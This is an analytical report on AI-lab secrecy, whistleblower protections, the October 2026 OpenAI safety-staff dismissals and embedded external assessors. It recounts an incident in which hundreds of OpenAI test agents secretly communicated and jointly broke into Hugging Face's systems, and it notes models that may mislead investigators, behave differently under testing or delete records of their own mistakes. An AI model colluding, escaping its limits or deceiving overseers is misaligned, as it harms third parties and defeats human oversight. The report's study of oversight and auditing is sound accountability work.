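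Outsiders still can't tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, somebody inside the company would blow the whistle.

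## Confidentiality and staff who speak to outsiders

The commenter who expected an Anthropic employee to expose a sham delay assumed that staff are free to tell outsiders what they know. Most have signed agreements that restrict this. Some of the secrecy protects the public, and safety staff have their own reasons to want it. But rules that keep dangerous information from thieves can also hide embarrassing information from the public.

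### Good reasons for secrecy

Anyone who copies the files that make up a trained model can run it without the company's monitoring and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. In 2024 researchers at RAND, a policy institute, listed 38 ways of stealing such files, from hacking to bribing staff. Thieves can also learn a lot from what employees write to one another. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in early 2023 and taken details of how its technology worked. Executives had told the staff and the board about the breach but not the public.

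Safety staff also discover things that would help an attacker. A tester who finds a prompt that gets a model to explain how to produce a nerve agent shouldn't publish it before the company has fixed the fault. Researchers who find security holes in ordinary software customarily tell the maker privately and publish after a set period, often 90 days. This is harder to do with AI models because the same prompt may work on several companies' models, and nobody can repair copies that people have already downloaded.

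Some safety results help people build stronger models. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier pattern in a text and continue it. By the end of the year, a team led from Stanford had used a test based on this finding to design a new kind of language model. The design did no known harm, but Anthropic's researchers had no say in how others used their paper.

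People discuss failures more openly when they don't expect their words to appear in the press. American pilots can report their mistakes to a confidential system at NASA, which has received more than two million reports since 1976. NASA removes names before publishing anything, and the FAA generally does not penalise a pilot for an accidental violation reported within ten days.

These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. A company should keep a model's files secret for as long as the model is dangerous, and an attack secret only until it has repaired the fault the attack exploits. NASA publishes mistakes without revealing who made them. None of the four reasons would justify forbidding staff to tell a regulator that the company had skipped a safety test.

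### A policy of not publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky helped found, tried something close to the "research closure" he recommended. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its results would stay internal unless staff specifically decided to release them.

MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how intelligent systems reason, and Soares thought a real advance might also help others build AGI before anybody could align it. Researchers who expected to publish had to worry about the danger of each new idea, and some were avoiding promising lines of thought because of where they might lead. Explaining the work to outsiders also took time. MIRI could still publish a withheld result later if it proved harmless, whereas publication was irreversible.

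Under the policy, outside researchers could no longer find errors in MIRI's work or build on it, and donors had to judge MIRI more by its people than by its papers. Some donors were willing to do so. In 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million, its largest grant until then. Secrecy also limited discussion within MIRI. Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left in 2017, when some projects were already secret, wrote in 2021 that MIRI had told staff not to ask one another what they were working on, in case the answer revealed that a secret project existed.

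In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research had largely failed, meaning that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it the main effort. In January 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, and it now spends much of its time telling people about the dangers of AI.

MIRI has published little of the secret work, so other researchers can't tell whether the policy kept anything dangerous from spreading, and they can't learn much from the failure. MIRI had no product or shareholders, so it had little commercial reason to hide its results. A company with the same policy would have such a reason, which would make it even harder for outsiders to know why it was silent.

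### When secrecy protects the employer

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of its systems. A rule against this protects trade secrets and other employees, but it also makes it hard to gather evidence against a manager.

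Companies can also decline to publish. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relays a WIRED report that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about negative findings from its economists, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over it.

OpenAI's exit agreements went further because they applied to people who no longer worked there. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and not to reveal the promise itself. Those who refused could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned). For many employees, these shares were worth far more than their savings.

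One effect was that outsiders could not tell whether safety researchers who left without complaining were content or had signed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and VentureBeat reported that he chose to give up his equity so that he could speak. The New York Times valued the equity at about $1.7 million.

Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents that contained the clause and had his signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar promises and said it was removing them.

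After OpenAI dropped the threat to cancel shares, it could still put financial pressure on critics. A private company's shares are hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale, so it can punish a critic by leaving her out. In July 2024 Senator Schatz's office (2024) published a letter in which five senators asked Altman to give up this power too. They also asked whether OpenAI had the whistleblower channels and protection from retaliation that it required of its suppliers.

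### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the dangers of AI were not yet illegal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by withholding vested shares or other earned benefits.
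2. It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will let staff raise concerns with any of these, or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most contentious, because it would let an employee decide that the other routes had failed. The signatories limited it by saying that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use the company's anonymous process once it had an adequate one. A company could therefore avoid most public disclosures by building a process that staff trusted.

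Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. The criticism is fair, but the letter was about confidentiality agreements, which may explain the lack of detail. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI remained anonymous.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had fired two researchers over alleged leaks, Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner disputed the charge, saying he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Neither the letter nor this dispute led to an agreed rule about what safety staff could discuss with outside colleagues, and two years later OpenAI faced a similar case.

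### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had also brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the attack independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Wang was a programme manager.

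Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's account of how the case began. In September The Information published an article about a design that improved the Astra model's performance but left less of its reasoning visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team found that some of them had been writing to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher then at Redwood Research, reportedly using disappearing messages. OpenAI suspected them of passing him details of its model designs.

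OpenAI told CBS News that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

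OpenAI had reasons to take a suspected leak seriously. Rivals and foreign governments would like to know how Astra works, and weeks earlier police had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. Disappearing messages also destroy the best evidence of what someone disclosed. However, people who handle secrets often use disappearing messages to guard against theft, so using them doesn't by itself show that anyone had something to hide from OpenAI.

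Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. Each also gave a separate account of the dismissal.

Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. The head of safety said the company no longer trusted Korbak, and a guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He added in the letter that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still developing its policies as the work went on, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.

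Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He said he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, consulted his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. According to the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He believes the company dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

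OpenAI said it fired Wang over her access to an executive's email. According to Wang, the executive had given her access to an email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT didn't. She says her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and that she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. Her account does not involve outside groups.

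All three deny being the source for The Information. They say they had no motive, since the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for designs that hide a model's reasoning. They also mention a rumour that they had shared a memo written for the board, and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

### What outsiders can and can't tell

OpenAI had made Korbak a contact for METR. Balesni acknowledges sharing edited documents outside the company, and Wang acknowledges opening the email. They disagree with OpenAI about whether any of this broke a rule serious enough to justify dismissal.

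The three gave largely separate accounts, while OpenAI described a single pattern. Both could be accurate. Investigators looking for a leak often find unrelated violations, and a company that can't prove who leaked may still lose confidence in the people it has questioned. A company that wanted to remove troublesome employees could also search until it found a violation for each. The public evidence does not rule out either explanation.

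Settling the matter would require at least the policies in force in August and September, the documents Balesni shared, and whatever remains of the Signal chats. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish these, such as its former employees' privacy or the secrets in the documents, but it could show them to somebody independent. By the end of October it had not publicly explained which rule each person broke or who received what.

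On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman 11 sets of questions about three people OpenAI had fired, with a deadline of 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

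The lawmakers called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". In their letter, however, the researchers say they were doing their jobs with permission, and they do not claim to have reported wrongdoing to outsiders.

The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The later warning signs seem not to have got past junior staff, but if the newspaper is right, executives had already received a more general warning and it had changed nothing.

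### The effect on colleagues

Korbak and colleagues said they worried most about the people still at OpenAI. They argued that if conduct that was normal in September could lead to dismissal in October, nobody would know what was allowed. They asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, and to preserve people's ability to follow models' reasoning.

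Even a small risk of dismissal can discourage staff from talking to outsiders. Suppose a researcher will lose $3 million in shares if OpenAI fires her, and she thinks calling an outside expert has a 1% chance of getting her fired. The call costs her $30,000 on average, while the benefit of any advice goes mostly to the company and the public. She will probably not call without written permission, and she may also stop asking colleagues awkward questions that could draw attention to her.

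So far the evidence of such an effect comes mainly from the three dismissed employees, who say their former colleagues are afraid to speak. They were well placed to hear this, but they also have an interest in how people see their dismissal. OpenAI could find out whether its staff are afraid by surveying them anonymously, as Boeing did with the employees who certified its aircraft.

The dismissals could also do some good if OpenAI's account is correct. Staff who share unreleased designs because they trust a friend's judgement may become more careful, and executives may be more willing to share secrets with safety researchers if they know the company enforces its rules. But staff need to know what the offence was to learn the right lesson from it.

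### What whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US state law written to protect whistleblowers at frontier AI companies. It bars companies from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger, and from using contracts to stop them from reporting one. The European Union's whistleblower protections, which already applied in many fields, have covered people who report breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. US Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced a bill in May 2025 that would give similar protection nationally.

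| | People it covers | Reports it protects | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
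| EU rules | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | A breach of the AI Act | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances |
| Grassley's bill | Employees and contractors | A breach of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that could allow theft, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, federal regulators and Congress |

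Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI system helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A tester who found a model deleting records of its own mistakes would probably not be reporting such a risk. She might still be protected if the company had lied to the public about a catastrophic risk, because that would breach SB 53 itself.

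Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who has made a report, and inform directors at least quarterly. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This makes it harder for a company to use a minor violation as an excuse to dismiss her.

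The European rules cover more people, and they protect a worker who goes to the press if a public authority fails to act in time or if she reasonably believes the danger to the public is imminent. It is unclear how much this helps a researcher who lives and works in San Francisco, where a European court may have no authority over her employer.

Older federal laws fill some of the gaps. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible breaches of securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Whistleblowers complained to the SEC in 2024 that OpenAI's agreements did this. Employees of listed companies, including Anthropic since November, have further protection when they report fraud against shareholders. An employee who knew that their company had misled investors about a safety test could therefore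 report a financial offence even if the danger fell below SB 53's threshold. A 2016 federal law also lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of law.

None of these laws clearly protects a conversation with METR or with a researcher at Redwood. SB 53 covers disclosures to the attorney general and federal authorities, but not to the "independent organisation with relevant expertise" that the Right to Warn signatories wanted. Most of what safety researchers need to discuss is too tentative to count as a report of wrongdoing. OpenAI's own rules determined whether Korbak and Balesni could do the technical work with outside colleagues that they described.

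### A rule for talking to outsiders

A company could start its confidentiality rule by dividing information into three classes, to protect its secrets and let safety staff know what they may share. Anyone may discuss open information, which includes published results, general methods and personal opinions, even critical ones. Named employees may share restricted information, such as test results, incident records and weaknesses in monitoring, with named outsiders who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Unreleased designs, passwords and the models' files are closed, and sharing any of them requires separate approval.

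Each project with an outside group would begin with a manager signing a single page that lists the contacts on both sides, the kinds of information they may discuss and the date the permission ends. The researcher would ask a named officer about anything the page does not cover, and the officer must reply in writing within two working days. If the officer refuses or doesn't reply, the researcher could appeal. Staff would use company accounts that keep their messages.

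A small panel, with most members from outside management, would hear the appeals. The Safety and Security Committee could appoint it at OpenAI, and the directors elected by the trust could do so at Anthropic. The panel would also review dismissals. A company that suspects a leak has to be able to cut off an employee's access within minutes, but it could keep paying her until the panel has read the charge, the evidence and her reply. The rule should also borrow from the pilots' reporting system, so that an honest mistake reported within a day is not grounds for dismissal.

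If this rule had existed in September 2026, it would have helped Korbak and OpenAI settle their dispute. The signed page would have named METR and listed the Hugging Face records he could share, and the panel could have compared that page with what he told METR. Korbak says OpenAI was still developing its policies, while OpenAI says they were clear. The page would have shown the date of each change, and the panel would have judged him by the version in force when he spoke.

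Under this rule, Balesni would have needed written approval for each company and safety group he dealt with, as well as the support of senior colleagues. Someone else would also have checked the documents, because a person who believes in a project is a poor judge of what its documents reveal. If any of the three sent Greenblatt details of an unreleased design without approval, they would have broken the rule, however good their reasons, but they would have been free to exchange opinions about published work. If the messages had been on a company account, the panel could have found out what was shared, and OpenAI would have had less reason to ask for anyone's personal phone.

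Wang's case would have depended on the IT department's records, which should show when she asked for her access to be removed and when she reported opening the email. If they matched her account, the panel would presumably have kept her on. If they showed that she had opened many of the executive's messages over several weeks, OpenAI would have had good grounds to dismiss her, and the panel could have confirmed the dismissal.

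The rule would not have stopped the leak to The Information, because the leaker was unlikely to ask for approval. A company could also abuse the rule by naming only outsiders who rarely criticise the company, or by refusing every awkward request. Staff therefore need some contacts they can approach without permission. These should include the board, the authorities listed in SB 53, and one independent technical organisation, bound to secrecy, that can tell a worried researcher whether her evidence is strong enough to take to the attorney general.

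## Outside assessors inside the company

A company can keep its safety records secret and still be held accountable for them if an outsider sees the evidence and tells the public what it shows. OpenAI tried this after an attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test, about 1,200 AI agents that should have had no contact with one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

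OpenAI let three researchers examine what had happened: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what the agents did and the conditions under which the researchers worked.

### The terms of the investigation

On 29 July the researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test's design had contributed. This was a fair question, but it was also the only one whose answer could take some of the blame off the models.

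Wijk and colleagues wrote that other questions were out of scope, including whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs would be effective. The investigation could therefore show what the agents did, but not why OpenAI had failed to prevent it or how likely it was to happen again.

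According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should also look for the causes in training and check whether the developer's remedies address them, which could take weeks or months. METR accepts that a narrower inquiry can give the public basic facts sooner. By that standard the August report was a useful first stage, but two weeks after it appeared, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) still called the investigation incomplete and limited in scope.

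OpenAI also chose the dates. In a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. The investigators say that OpenAI set a period of 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, but that virtually all the data came from the last seven. OpenAI did share at least one earlier transcript when the investigators asked. By OpenAI's own account, however, agents had been communicating without permission since May, and the intrusion into its systems continued after 13 July.

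Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators any information, why it had given them data for only a limited period, and whether they had seen complete logs of the operation. He also asked whether the investigators had received data on a German website that the agents had taken over, and what part the Safety and Security Committee had played in the work with outside auditors. He wanted answers by 24 September. The question about the website matters because investigators can report that a company refused to share records only if they knew to request them.

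### What the investigators could see and publish

OpenAI at first planned for the researchers to spend two days on its premises. It gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. If an agent had helped in a way the search didn't cover, its transcripts would have been missing. When the researchers wrote about such gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search.

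They then checked the new set themselves by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Other assessors could also use one of a company's records to test whether another is complete.

The return visits count in OpenAI's favour, since a company that wanted a shallow report could have stopped after two days. But OpenAI had to invite the researchers each time. They could request data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems, and they could not run experiments on the unreleased model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to that model either.

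The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The researchers found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. With more time or a larger team, they could have checked more of its work by hand.

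METR took no payment for the investigation, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The researchers stated at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Axios quoted Senator Josh Hawley's complaint that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", but he was referring to the company's own separate report.

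OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes in response. They acknowledged in a footnote that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. The pressure they described would exist even without any payment.

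Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was worth. One wrote that nobody should call the report independent, because METR's access to future incidents depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Another pointed to the return visits. A third thought it much better than having only the company's account. The report deserves a good deal of trust on what the agents did, where the researchers could check the evidence, but it contains no assessment of how well OpenAI had managed the risk.

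### Why assessors want to work inside

Until recently, outside testers usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, which a tester can't learn from the model. And some models notice when they are being tested and may behave differently. The Hugging Face attack illustrates the first problem, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved.

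Some safety records have to stay secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a compromise in which evaluators see these records and publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks. The public then has to trust the evaluators, but doesn't have to rely on the company's word alone.

An outside assessor normally cannot fine a company or stop a launch. It can only inform people who can, or embarrass the company in public, so its influence depends heavily on what it may publish and when. An assessor with full access but no permission to publish could only advise the company.

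### The promises of September

On 12 September Dario Amodei promised that independent evaluators would work inside Anthropic permanently. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The same day, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

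Amodei's version is easier to check because it compares the assessors' access with that of a named team, which gives outsiders something definite to ask about. "Employee-like" could describe very different levels of access, since a company's employees include both its head of safety and a new recruit in sales.

Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's summary, signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge is much weaker than either chief executive's promise, because a company could partner with an auditor and still show it very little.

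Six days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

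On 22 September OpenAI set out its own principles. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan to have outsiders examine the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing the risks of an activity adequately. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound and whether staff followed the conditions in the argument. But AI companies would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. A delay makes sense if the finding would help an attacker, but without a fixed limit it could also keep unfavorable findings from the public until after a launch.

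Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. On 5 November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development, which raised concern in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The report came out two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, so the company evidently let outsiders publish an uncomfortable finding at a sensitive time. But this was not a very hard test of the pledge, because investors may have liked the news that Anthropic's research was getting faster.

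### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers all of them credible.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with a list of approved employees they can talk to |
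| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour during training, followed by a separate assessment of monitoring | The first phase covers a single large training run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch problems such as deception | Six weeks, with access to a handful of models |

METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, which is an improvement on working from seven agreed questions. Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. This work is useful, but it gives outsiders less evidence for judging the company.

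Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses the organisation's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. METR's team had the same right, so it could tell readers what OpenAI had left out of scope in August.

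Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer mentioned that his team had cut a safety test from ten days to two. The rule keeps gossip and honest mistakes out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over awkward facts that exist only in people's memories. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

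### Transluce's terms

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce published the terms of its agreement in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will review the tests OpenAI uses to check whether its models deceive, manipulate or cheat.

The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. That is less than half the usual gap between major model releases, so Transluce's staff are unlikely to follow a model from training to launch. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so until they do, Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

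Transluce will have access to a handful of models and their written reasoning, including at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use. It will also see some of the company's internal tests, many transcripts of earlier runs and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. It is allowed to use some of its own tools. OpenAI will decide whether to grant requests for anything else. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

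Letting an outside assessor choose even a small sample of a company's tests can be more informative than showing it a large sample that the company chose. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI has 50 tests, 15 of which are poor, and shows Transluce ten. If OpenAI picks the ten, all of them could be good, and a favourable report would reveal nothing about the other 40. If Transluce draws ten at random, the chance that it sees no poor ones is less than 2 per cent.

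OpenAI does not pay Transluce or its staff, though it covers compute costs and provides equipment and desks. Transluce therefore has no fee to lose if it criticises the company. But donors then have to pay its researchers to check the work of a business that could easily afford to pay them itself, and this limits how much a small non-profit can do.

Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each staff member it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Any company would want to know who will read its secrets, but a vague objection about confidentiality could also keep out a well-informed critic. OpenAI could reduce suspicion of this by giving Transluce a written reason for each rejection and letting it publish the number of rejections.

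Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, which includes nearly everything an embedded assessor learns. Suppose Transluce found that a test for deception missed four lies in ten. OpenAI could ask it to remove the figure, the examples and the description of the test, leaving only a sentence about "significant weaknesses". Transluce may say if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but readers would still have to take the conclusion on trust.

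Transluce also can't publish any results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, which is probably the most serious restriction. If the same rule had applied in August, Wijk and colleagues could not have told the public about the behaviour of 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in hiding how an unreleased model works, but it could redact the design and still let the assessor report what the model did.

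OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted report, which should make the committee less dependent on the company's own documents. Transluce first raises any disagreement about access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI, and can then take it to executives and the committee. It may also go to the committee directly. This is a real appeal because the committee is separate from the company's management, but nobody outside OpenAI's structure can settle the dispute.

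### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint to NPR about the whole programme. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, who help assessors find their blind spots, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If someone who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

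OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and can obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

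Companies have good reasons not to open all internal messages to outsiders. Staff write to one another about illnesses, salaries and unreleased designs, and if they knew an assessor was reading, they might move the important conversations elsewhere. After the October dismissals, a researcher may also talk more freely to Apollo if OpenAI has put her on the list of approved employees. But a worried employee who is not on the list can't approach Apollo without OpenAI finding out. An assessor could instead search the messages of particular projects for particular weeks, and set aside a few hours a week for confidential visits from any employee.

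Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily invited credible assessors, but he concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He thinks it plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, the promise OpenAI mentioned in its announcement. He seems right on both points. The agreements are pilots, and OpenAI could still expand them into what Altman described, but they show how easily a company can replace a demanding promise with a looser one made the same month.

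### Rules for independence

Early in 2026, before any of these agreements, Miles Brundage and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes four levels of assurance. Brundage used to lead OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. At the lowest level, auditors examine a company's systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Transluce's six weeks are much closer to the lowest level.

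The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators. Transluce will use it to describe the conditions of its pilot. If other assessors do the same, readers will be able to compare assessments without having to work out the conditions from each announcement.

The independence rules in these proposals include registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and limits on income from one client. A register lists anything that could bias an assessor, such as shares, consulting work or a spouse's job at the company. Goodfire's case shows why registers need to cover more than fees. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Readers of Goodfire's findings should know about the offer, even though refusing it may be a sign of independence.

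A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between the assessor and the company. Without one, a researcher could judge OpenAI's tests in the spring and work there in the autumn, and she might be thinking about the job while she wrote the report. The period also needs to apply to former employees, so that they don't assess work they helped to create. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Long periods can exclude well-qualified assessors, because the field is small and many of the people who understand frontier models best have recently worked at a company that trains them.

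The income limit addresses the fear of losing a large client. With a 10 per cent limit, an assessor that earns $20 million a year could take no more than $2 million from any one company, and could survive losing that client. But there are few frontier AI companies. If four of them supplied all of an assessor's income, at least one would supply a quarter or more. A strict limit therefore forces assessors to get some of their income from donors, governments or clients in other industries.

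Accenture easily meets an income limit but still has a conflict of interest. If Anthropic paid it the full $1 billion over five years, Accenture would receive an average of $200 million a year, less than a third of 1 per cent of its revenue of about $70 billion. But according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It relies on Anthropic's product in its own business, so a damaging report could hurt both firms. A month after choosing Accenture, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has not publicly shown how Accenture meets that standard.

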